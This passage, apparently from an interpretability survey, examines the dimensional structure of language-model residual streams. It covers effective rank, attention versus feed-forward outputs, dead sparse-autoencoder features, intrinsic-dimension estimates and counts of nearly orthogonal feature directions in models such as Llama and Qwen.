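A few spike tokens can dominate any measure based on variance, so an estimate for ordinary tokens has to leave them out. Wang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates. They collected 10 million vectors from the middle of the network while it processed web pages, code and scientific papers. They dropped the rare vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average, centred the rest, and computed the effective rank from the singular values themselves (g = 1 in the earlier formula).

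The residual stream had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88% of its 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank was 3,664 a quarter of the way through the network and 3,634 three quarters of the way through. The vectors that feed-forward blocks add to the stream also had about 90% of full rank, while those from attention blocks had only about 60%, with effective ranks of 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654 at successive depths.

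In other models, attention outputs also have a lower effective rank than feed-forward outputs, but the residual stream is not always close to full rank. The numbers below are effective ranks in the middle layer.

| Model and text | d_model | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed text | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160M, mixed text | 768 | 434 | 594 | 662 |
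| Pythia-2.8B, mixed text | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed text | 2,560 | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

The low values for Qwen3-4B and for Qwen3-8B on code may come from spike tokens that the filter missed. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens are spikes of equal length and all other tokens share a much smaller length. The spikes then lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the average, however long they are. The filter removes them only if this exceeds five, which requires p to be below 1/26. First tokens are much rarer than that, but if a model had spikes on a common token, such as the line break in code, the filter would keep them all. Very long spikes also raise the cutoff, which lets moderately long ones through.

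### Why attention writes into fewer dimensions

Each attention block of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128-dimensional outputs. The block concatenates these outputs into a 4,096-dimensional vector, multiplies it by a learned square matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. If the heads wrote into separate subspaces, together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream.

Wang and colleagues split the variance of the block's output into two factors. Let Z be the matrix of side-by-side head outputs, one row per token, so that the block's output is $O = ZW_O$. Along a unit direction e of the residual stream, the variance is

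$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\cdot\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W_O e, \quad \hat v = v/\|v\|.$$

The first factor is how much the heads' outputs vary along the matching direction, and the second is how strongly $W_O$ scales this variation. For the strongest output directions, the total depends mostly on the first factor. The steep fall among the weakest directions comes mainly from $W_O$, which writes almost nothing to part of the residual stream.

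Even if the head outputs filled all 4,096 dimensions evenly and $W_O$ had independent random entries, the effective rank of the product would be only about 80% of the maximum, because a random square matrix stretches some directions much more than others. Training accounts for the rest of the loss, from 80% to 60%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subspaces of different heads overlap, so together they cover fewer dimensions than the sum of their sizes. The low rank appears both in models where each head has its own keys and values and in models where several heads share them, so sharing isn't the cause.

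The residual stream can stay close to full rank anyway. By the middle of the network it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of about 32 blocks. Half of these are feed-forward blocks, which write to nearly every direction.

### Unused features in sparse autoencoders

The low rank of attention outputs may explain why many of the directions learned by sparse autoencoders end up dead. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are coordinates, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the directions as features. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 directions on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the dead ones, which they define as those that never become active in 10 million tokens.

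| Activations | Effective rank | Dead, 32 active per token | Dead, 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

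Attention outputs always have more dead directions than the residual stream at the same depth, but effective rank can't be the only cause of dead directions. The three effective ranks for the residual stream are within 2% of each other, while the share of dead directions ranges from 0.3% to 45.7% when 32 directions are active.

An autoencoder normally starts from random directions, which lie partly in dimensions where attention outputs hardly vary. Wang and colleagues instead projected the starting directions onto the 768 strongest singular directions of the data. With 50 directions active per token, the number of dead directions fell from 16,144 to 4, and the reconstruction error fell by about 5%. Projecting the starting directions onto random subspaces made the autoencoders worse, so the improvement depends on choosing the strong directions. The method made little difference in the residual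 stream, which has few dimensions where the data hardly varies.

This is good evidence that a mismatch between the starting directions and the data produces dead features, although Wang and colleagues consider the exact mechanism unresolved. In an autoencoder with a million directions, they needed both the new starting directions and an optimizer that doesn't update inactive directions to lower the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

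The directions that remained in use lie almost entirely outside the weak subspace. In one autoencoder, none of the roughly 25,500 such directions had a cosine of 0.15 or more with it. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.5 with a subspace that covers a quarter of the dimensions. Either the weak subspace holds no features of its own, or it holds features whose signals are too faint for the autoencoder to learn.

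### One component or two thousand

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports results that seem incompatible with a residual stream that uses nearly all its dimensions. Li and Subramani ran English sentences through 19 models, took the residual stream at nouns, verbs and adjectives, and counted the principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance.

| Model | d_model | 50% of variance, middle layer | 90%, first layer | 90%, middle layer | 90%, last layer |
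|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B are closer than they look. Wang and colleagues calculate an effective rank of 3,611 from the singular values, while Li and Subramani count 2,051 components using the squared singular values, which are more unequal. If the logarithms of the singular values are normally distributed, an effective rank of 88% of full with g = 1 corresponds to 60% with g = 2 and a participation ratio of 36%, and 61% of the components hold 90% of the variance. Li and Subramani found that 50% of the components do, so their spectrum is somewhat more uneven than the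 normal distribution implies, but broadly similar.

In Li and Subramani's sample, 240 components are needed to account for half of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. This count also rules out the possibility that a single direction dominates the variance, which a high effective rank with g = 1 does not.

Both studies include GPT-2 small. One reports an effective rank of 656, while the other finds that a single component is enough to explain 90% of the variance. The choice of measure alone can't explain this gap. If one of 768 components holds 90% of the variance, the effective rank with g = 1 is at most 552, reached when all the other components are equal. An effective rank of 656 requires the largest component to hold less than about 73% of the variance, so the two samples of vectors must differ.

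The first token is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues removed extreme vectors. Li and Subramani took words from single sentences, which GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally read without a special token in front, so the first word becomes the spike token. Their English data contain 54,816 target words from 8,415 sentences. If a third of the sentences begin with a target word, about 5% of the sampled vectors come from the first position.

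That would be more than enough to produce the collapse. Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If ordinary vectors have a length of 100, a spike of 8,000 on one sampled word in 700 puts 90% of the variance along one direction. Principal component analysis normally centres the data, which would remove a constant offset but not such a spike.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest activations in the sample were only 30 to 40. Llama normally places a special token at the start, so the first word of the sentence comes second and its activations don't spike. The sample therefore probably missed Llama-3.1-8B's spikes. OLMo 2 may not have large spikes, since their size also depends on a model's normalization layers.

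The collapsed layers still contain detailed information about words. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share. Accuracy was 86.5% in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, where one component accounts for 90% of the variance, compared with 79.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. A control test with random labels showed that the classifiers partly memorized the words. But even with memorization, they need many dimensions to tell thousands of lexemes apart, and the leading component supplies only one number per word.

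### Directions with little variance

A model can depend heavily on a direction along which its activations vary little. Principal component analysis ranks components by their variance $s^2$ alone, but, as with BERT's outlier dimensions, the average squared effect of fixing a component at its mean is $w^2s^2$, where $w$ is the weight applied to it. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 matters as much as one with 10 if its weight is 100 times as large.

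To test which directions Llama-3.1-8B uses, Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest n components of the middle layer's activations, ran the rest of the model, and measured the loss $L_n$. They compared it with the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{full}}$, and the loss with the activations set to zero, $L_{\text{zero}}$:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

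Recovering 99% took 96.9% of the dimensions in the residual stream (about 3,969 of 4,096 components), 95.3% in the feed-forward output (about 3,904) and 39.1% in the attention output (about 1,602). Since about 2,050 components hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream, the model apparently relies on many of the roughly 2,000 that share the remaining 10%.

The 99% threshold is much looser for the residual stream than for an attention output. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about the text so far, while zeroing one attention output removes a single contribution. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss from 2 to 12, a 99% recovery still leaves an increase of 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. If zeroing an attention output raises the loss by 0.05, a 99% recovery leaves an increase of only 0.0005. The residual stream needs nearly all its dimensions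 even to meet the looser threshold, which makes the contrast with attention stronger.

However, spike tokens could inflate the figure for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues excluded extreme vectors when they computed the components, so a spike may point in a direction along which ordinary tokens barely vary. If the test also projected the first token onto the remaining components, deleting that direction would remove the spike, and removing the spike is enough to ruin Llama 2's predictions.

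*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) makes a model smaller by deleting low-variance directions. It runs sample text through the model, collects the vectors between two blocks in a matrix X and computes the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, ordered with the largest eigenvalue first. The first $D_{\text{small}}$ eigenvectors reconstruct X with the smallest squared error possible for that many dimensions. The method rotates the neighbouring weight matrices to these axes so that it can delete entire rows and columns, which makes the residual stream itself narrower. Each block has its own axes, so the method also adds a matrix to the residual connection to convert from one block's axes to the next's.

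The method is harsher than the test by Wang and colleagues because it narrows the stream between all blocks, and the errors add up. But it doesn't centre X, so a large constant offset, on which later weights may depend, counts as an important direction and is kept. *IrekoGPT* (2026) builds on the method and merges each layer's projection into the weights before analysing the next layer. Its criterion is still the reconstruction error of the vectors, so in both methods a low-variance direction is among the first removed, even if its reading weights are large.

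A third way of counting includes every direction that affects the output, however weakly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues developed it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to find the width, d, of models whose weights are secret. A model computes the scores for all next tokens by multiplying the unembedding matrix by a vector with d coordinates. Stacking the scores for many prompts therefore gives a matrix with at most d non-zero singular values, even if the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In practice, rounding errors keep the rest from being exactly zero, but they are still much smaller, so d can be read from where the singular values drop sharply.

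For Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 coordinates, the drop came at 2,047, and for a model with 768 coordinates it came at 757. Carlini and colleagues also used this method to find the widths of two OpenAI models, 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The final vectors of these models extend into practically every dimension. This is a weak requirement, because it counts any direction whose signal exceeds the rounding errors, so the loud coordinate in the earlier example would not lower the count.

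### Distances between neighbours

Estimates of intrinsic dimension, which allow for curved surfaces, are far smaller, typically around 20. A globe's surface, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two although it extends in three dimensions.

The most common method uses two distances for each point, $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second-nearest. If the points lie evenly on a D-dimensional surface, the number of points within a radius r grows as $r^D$, and the probability that $r_2$ is more than t times $r_1$ is $t^{-D}$. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first half of the time. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in a million cases. The average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is 1/D, so the estimate from N points is

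$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

An estimate of 20 means that the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general formula that compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all closer ones. Setting k = 2 gives the formula above.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that peak at 19 to 22 dimensions in each of six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 dimensions in models with widths from 768 to 4,096. If these estimates are accurate, the vectors lie on a surface with 1 to 3% as many dimensions as the residual stream, and the surface does not gain dimensions as models get wider.

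Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the estimates peak in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced this peak with 50,000 passages of 100 words, using the vector of each passage's last token. The estimates for OLMo, Pythia and Qwen peaked again near the last layer. Cheng and colleagues interpret the rise toward the middle layers as a phase in which the model combines words into more abstract information, which it then narrows down to a prediction.

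Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found compression in the middle layers rather than a peak, probably because their entropy includes the first token of each text. A sample of last tokens excludes these first tokens, which would hardly affect the distances between neighbours anyway because they are few and distant. Li and Subramani's component counts support this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, where their samples contain no large spikes, explaining 90% of the variance takes more components in the middle layer than in the first or last.

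### What the estimates depend on

Intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate when it is high, because the points are too sparse to have close neighbours. By a rough calculation, 10,000 points from a cloud that fills 4,096 dimensions evenly would give an estimate of only about 400. This bias is still too small to explain an estimate of 20.

The choice of words in the sample is a more serious problem. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) assembled eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that each end in a noun. The sets ranged from one that used the same noun throughout to one that used 10,000 different nouns. They compared the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its (k/2)-th, for values of k from 16 to 512.

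With n different nouns, each occurs m = 10,000/n times. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can be other uses of the same noun, and the estimate reflects how that noun's vector changes with context. If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be uses of other nouns, and the estimate reflects how nouns differ from one another. Osman and colleagues found that, for every k, the estimates rose from low to high values between these two points, as predicted. The rise began at 625 nouns for k = 16 and at about 20 nouns for k = 512.

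The way words are sampled can change which part of speech has the higher intrinsic dimension. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When Osman and colleagues sampled 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 uses of each word, prepositions had the higher value.

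By the same reasoning, the estimator that uses only two neighbours can draw both from a single word's cluster whenever the sample has at least three uses of that word. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a token's closest neighbours were uses of the same word. An estimate of 20 may therefore describe how one word's vector varies with context and leave out most of the differences between words. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) go further in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, arguing from theory and experiments that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations.

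### One number along a curve

Even a correct intrinsic dimension would be a poor guide to the number of feature directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because the count alone determines the position on it. But the curve bends through several dimensions, and six principal components are needed to capture 95% of its variance. A sparse dictionary similar to an autoencoder represents the same curve with ten features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually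 two or three are active at once.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the vector in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place. Deleting the leading components of the curve made predictions considerably worse only where the next token was a line break.

A straight line would be enough to store the count, and a linear readout recovers it quite accurately. But along a straight line, a dot product can only rise or fall steadily, so no readout could respond mainly to counts near 42. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would allow this, but would take 150 dimensions. The curve uses fewer dimensions, so the directions for different counts interfere. A readout for 42 responds most strongly to nearby counts, but also gives weaker negative and then positive responses to counts farther away. Gurnee and colleagues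 obtained the same pattern when they took points on a circle, made each similar only to its neighbours, and projected them onto the best five dimensions.

With sparse features, the gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of directions is even larger. Suppose every vector is a weighted sum of 50 directions from a dictionary of 32,768, as in some of the autoencoders that Wang and colleagues trained. Near any one vector, as long as the same 50 directions stay active, only their 50 strengths can vary, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 50. This limit holds even though the whole dictionary can span all 4,096 dimensions, and it would be the same for a dictionary of a million directions. Estimates between 5 and 38 are therefore compatible with a residual stream that holds a very large number of features, if only a few are active at a time.

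## Counting nearly orthogonal directions in Llama 2 7B

The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a residual stream that loses a tenth of its dimensions loses much more than a tenth of its room for features. Calculating the loss requires a formula for the number of directions and a value for ε, the largest cosine that still counts as nearly orthogonal. Guha (2026) proposes both in *Representational Capacity* and applies them to dozens of open models, including Llama 2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates.

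### From dimensions to directions

The usual starting point is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about projecting points into fewer dimensions with little distortion. It implies that d dimensions have room for k directions with pairwise cosines no larger than ε whenever

$$k \leq \exp\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{C}\right),$$

where C depends on the method of proof. Guha estimates an ε of 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B. With C = 8, the best proven value that Guha cites, k is only 8. Guha also generated 1,000 random sets of vectors for each combination of k and d and kept the set whose largest cosine was smallest. These sets fit the formula with C ≈ 3.03, which raises k to 277.

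The lemma gives a number of directions that certainly fit, so both figures are lower bounds. The 4,096 coordinate axes are exactly orthogonal to one another, so 277 can't be the limit. Guha instead reads both figures as upper bounds that the trained model somehow exceeds, since it has separate vectors for 32,000 tokens.

Random vectors are also a poor guide to what training can achieve, so Guha let an optimizer arrange them. Starting from k random unit vectors, it reduced the sum of all pairwise cosines raised to a power between 40 and 60, a sum that depends almost entirely on the largest cosines. Guha ran it in 13 spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions, with 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. A formula with one fitted constant matched the results with an average error of 7.9%:

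$$k \leq d\,\exp\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{1.293}\right).$$

For Llama 2 7B, the one-constant formula gives about 2.2 billion directions. A version with four fitted constants has a slightly smaller average error, 5.4%, and gives 40 million. The two formulas fit the tested cases almost equally well but differ 54-fold here because both extrapolate far beyond 32,000 vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the one-constant formula gives a largest cosine of only about 0.025 for Guha's largest set, so the tests at this width never came near 0.0645.

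Neither formula gives an upper bound, although Guha calls the result one. Constructions from coding theory fit many more nearly orthogonal directions into some spaces. When d is a power of four, as 4,096 is, there are d/2 + 1 sets of coordinate axes such that any two axes from different sets have a cosine of exactly ±1/√d. This makes 8.4 million directions with an ε of 0.0156, where the one-constant formula gives fewer than 9,000. Training is unlikely to find such an exact pattern, so an optimizer's results may still be a better guide to a trained model.

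Interference from several active features can add up, so a small ε for each pair does not guarantee an accurate readout. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (ICML 2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng work out how many dimensions a linear readout needs if at most s of m features are active at once. In the worst case all s contributions have the same sign, so keeping every cosine below 1/s of the permitted error is enough. This takes order s² log m dimensions. They prove that this is close to the best possible, because any linear readout needs at least order (s²/log s) log(m/s) dimensions. A nonlinear decoder needs only order s log(m/s). For a fixed s, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d. The results do not specify the constants, so we cannot calculate a figure for Llama 2 from them.

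With 50 active features of equal strength and an ε of 0.0645, the worst-case interference is 49 × 0.0645, or about 3.2 times the signal. If the signs are random, it is typically no more than about 0.45 times the signal. This ε is therefore adequate for typical combinations of features but not for all of them.

### Where the value of ε comes from

Guha takes ε from the input embeddings, not from the residual stream in later layers. Guha computes the cosine between every pair of token embeddings and sets ε to the mean plus two standard deviations. Guha reasons that pairs above this threshold are mostly related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", while pairs below it show how much accidental overlap the model tolerates. Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic and that applying it to features is a hypothesis.

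Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean cosine of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's method would give them an ε of 0.031, about half the 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B's trained embeddings. The Llama value therefore does not show that training packed the embeddings tightly. By definition, some pairs also have cosines above ε, about 2% if the cosines follow a normal distribution, so the 32,000 embeddings are not an example of 32,000 directions whose cosines all stay below 0.0645.

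Small differences in ε have large effects, as these estimates from the four-constant formula show.

| Model | d_model | ε | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 4,096 | 0.049 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 4,096 | 0.070 | 133 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
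| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 122 billion |

The first four models have the same width, but the largest of their estimates is 75 times the smallest. Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as Llama 2 7B, yet its estimate is almost the same.

Guha finds that models fall into two classes, with ε either below 0.1 or above 0.2. The models above 0.2 are mostly narrower ones, such as Llama 3.2 1B and the small Qwen models, and nearly all of them use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Guha considers the formula meaningless for this class. At a width of 2,048 and an ε of 0.25, it would allow 2 × 10²⁰ directions.

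The mean cosine in the high class is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which Guha takes as evidence that these embeddings do not use superposition. But a high mean cosine indicates a shared offset, as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Guha does not subtract the average embedding before computing the cosines, and doing so might move some of these models into the low class.

Within the low class, wider models tend to have a smaller ε. Guha suggests that these models may trade capacity for less interference. A simpler explanation for at least part of the trend is that the cosines of random vectors also shrink as 1/√d. If ε shrank at exactly this rate, dε² would stay constant, and the estimated number of directions would grow only in proportion to the width.

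### The price of a lost dimension

Anisotropy increases the overlap between vectors by an amount that depends only on the participation ratio. Take two independent vectors x and y from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, whose covariance matrix Σ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. For a fixed x, the dot product x · y has variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. Averaging over x gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot y)^2\big] = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i,$$

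and therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot y)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|y\|^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{PR}}.$$

Vectors with 4,096 coordinates but a participation ratio of 100 overlap as much as random vectors in 100 dimensions, with typical cosines of about 0.1. If feature directions had the same uneven spectrum as the activations, they would overlap this much.

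To estimate the cost in directions, one can put a smaller d into Guha's formulas while keeping ε at 0.0645.

| Dimensions left | One constant | Reduction | Four constants | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.2 billion | none | 40 million | none |
| 4,093 (three lost) | 2.1 billion | 1% | 40 million | 0.5% |
| 3,686 (10% lost) | 520 million | 4-fold | 19 million | 2-fold |
| 2,458 (40% lost) | 6.7 million | over 300-fold | 1.5 million | 27-fold |
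| 100 | about 140 | 16-million-fold | about 170 | 240,000-fold |

Losing a few outlier coordinates barely changes the number of nearly orthogonal directions, but losing 40% of the dimensions reduces it greatly by either formula. Half the dimensions would hold about 1.5 million directions by the one-constant formula. This is more than the square root of the full count of 2.2 billion, about 47,000, because halving d reduces the exponential factor to its square root but only halves the factor d.

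The last row can be checked against a theorem. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use Welch's bound, which says that the largest cosine among k unit vectors in d dimensions is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-d}{d\,(k-1)}}.$$

For an ε of 0.0645, this bound permits at most 170 directions in 100 dimensions, close to both estimates. It stops limiting k once d exceeds 1/ε², which is about 240 here. Below that width, there are not exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions to lose.

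These calculations treat each dimension as either fully usable or missing, but real spectra fall off gradually. For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the one-constant formula gives a 5-fold loss of nearly orthogonal directions with the effective rank of 3,611, and a loss of about 1,400-fold with the 2,051 components that hold 90% of the variance, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of cutoff.

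### Low variance and low noise

A more basic objection to any variance cutoff is that large reading weights can make up for a small variance, so a weak direction is limited by the noise along it rather than by its variance.

Suppose that a feature has direction w and a strength with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and that everything else in the residual stream, including rounding errors, has covariance matrix N. A block that reads with weight vector r then receives a signal-to-noise ratio of

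$$\mathrm{SNR}(r) = \frac{\sigma_a^2\,(r\cdot w)^2}{r^\top N r}.$$

Scaling r multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio is largest when r is proportional to $N^{-1}w$, where it equals $\sigma_a^2\,w^\top N^{-1}w$. A small signal in a direction with even smaller noise can therefore be easier to read than a large signal in a noisy direction.

A feature can overlap a loud coordinate as long as its reader ignores that coordinate. In the earlier example, the feature had a cosine of 0.05 to the loud coordinate, and its reader picked up noise of about 5 only because it pointed along the feature's own direction. A reader that ignores the loud coordinate reduces the noise to about 1 and loses only 0.25% of the squared signal.

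Rounding is one unavoidable source of noise. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a 7-bit mantissa. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) puts bfloat16's relative rounding error at up to 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, eight times that of float16, the other common 16-bit format.

Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2 but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, so adding 3 to a coordinate with the value 1,504 leaves it unchanged.

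A massive activation therefore makes its own coordinate useless for small signals on that token, because representable values near 2,400 are 16 apart, while typical values in Llama 2 7B are around 0.2. If the model instead spread the same length evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each would have the value 37.5, where representable values are 0.25 apart. The total variance of the rounding errors is the same in both cases, but a single large coordinate takes all of it, while the even spread gives every coordinate an error of about 0.07. Aligning a massive activation with one coordinate can therefore keep this rounding error out of the others.

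For ordinary tokens, rounding does little to limit the number of usable dimensions. *TTrace* (2025) measured the accumulated errors in a GPT model trained in bfloat16 and found that they stay within a small multiple of the format's precision, with similar results for Llama. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker half of the principal components holds 10% of the variance, so their average standard deviation is roughly 45% of what it would be if all components were equal. This is more than 100 times the error from a single rounding. The very weakest components may be much closer in size to the rounding error, but that is not a reason to dismiss the whole weaker half. Interference from other features is likely to be a stricter limit than rounding.

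### Which angles matter

If a feature's reader can differ from its direction, the directions of different features don't have to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues show that each reader only has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$ and choose two more vectors, $a^*$ and $b^*$, that are nearly orthogonal to them and to each other. Feature i then has the direction $c_i + \lambda a^*$ and the reader $c_i + \lambda b^*$. When λ is large, all the directions are nearly parallel, and so are all the readers, but the dot product between one feature's reader and another's direction remains small.

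This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if no direction or reader may be longer than 1 and the readout has to be almost exact, each reader must point nearly along its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. The Euclidean angles between features are therefore most informative when a model cannot use large weights.

Sparse autoencoders also learn separate directions for reading and writing. The encoder determines whether a feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction it adds to the reconstruction. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), encoder directions turn away from typical activations so that most features stay inactive. The paper therefore compares features by their decoder directions, as do most studies of feature geometry.

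More fundamentally, a model's behaviour does not determine these angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix A and the residual stream's final vectors by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every token's score the same. But it can change the angles greatly. For example, the final vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing their first coordinates by 10 makes them orthogonal, and multiplying the first coordinates of the unembedding vectors by 10 restores the original scores.

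Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, respond by choosing an inner product to suit the concepts. Their causal inner product, which they tested on Llama 2, is zero for any two concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of a person in it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes the problem. Versions of the hypothesis that features are directions differ in which transformed representations they count as the same.

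Changing the inner product can also produce orthogonality that means little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post about the work of Park and co-authors, objects that the orthogonality they observe appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. This may be because an inner product that equalizes the variances raises the participation ratio to the full number of dimensions, d. By the overlap formula, the typical cosine then falls to 1/√d whether or not the concepts are related.

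The choice of inner product is more constrained inside the network than at the output, because normalization layers use a vector's length in the original coordinates.

### Directions that models and autoencoders learn

Liu and colleagues treated each token's unembedding vector as a feature and measured the mean squared cosine between these vectors in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The mean squared cosine is one over the participation ratio (computed here without centring), so the participation ratio grew roughly in proportion to width. Wider models therefore do not seem to leave a growing share of their dimensions unused.

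They connect this result to the way loss falls with model size. In a toy model that stores many more features than it has dimensions, the loss also fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $1/d^{0.91}$. But random vectors also have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, so the 1/d pattern does not show that training found an especially good arrangement. A model also has to represent features other than tokens.

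*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) examined features inside Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, using the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. The variances of these directions along their 100 largest principal components follow a power law. In layer 12, the variance of the i-th component is proportional to about $i^{-0.47}$, so the 100th has about a ninth of the variance of the first. The decline is gentler in layers 0 and 24, with exponents of −0.24 and −0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer components.

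Even the steepest of these slopes implies only moderate compression. If that power law held across all 2,304 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 1,200, and the typical cosine would be 0.029, compared with 0.021 for random directions. The activations themselves follow a less steep power law.

The average cosine also hides local structure. Li and colleagues found that features often active in the same 256-token stretch have more similar directions than expected by chance. Features for code and mathematics, for example, form a group. This could make interference worse than the average cosine suggests, because features interfere only when they are active together. However, features can be active in the same stretch without being active on the same token.

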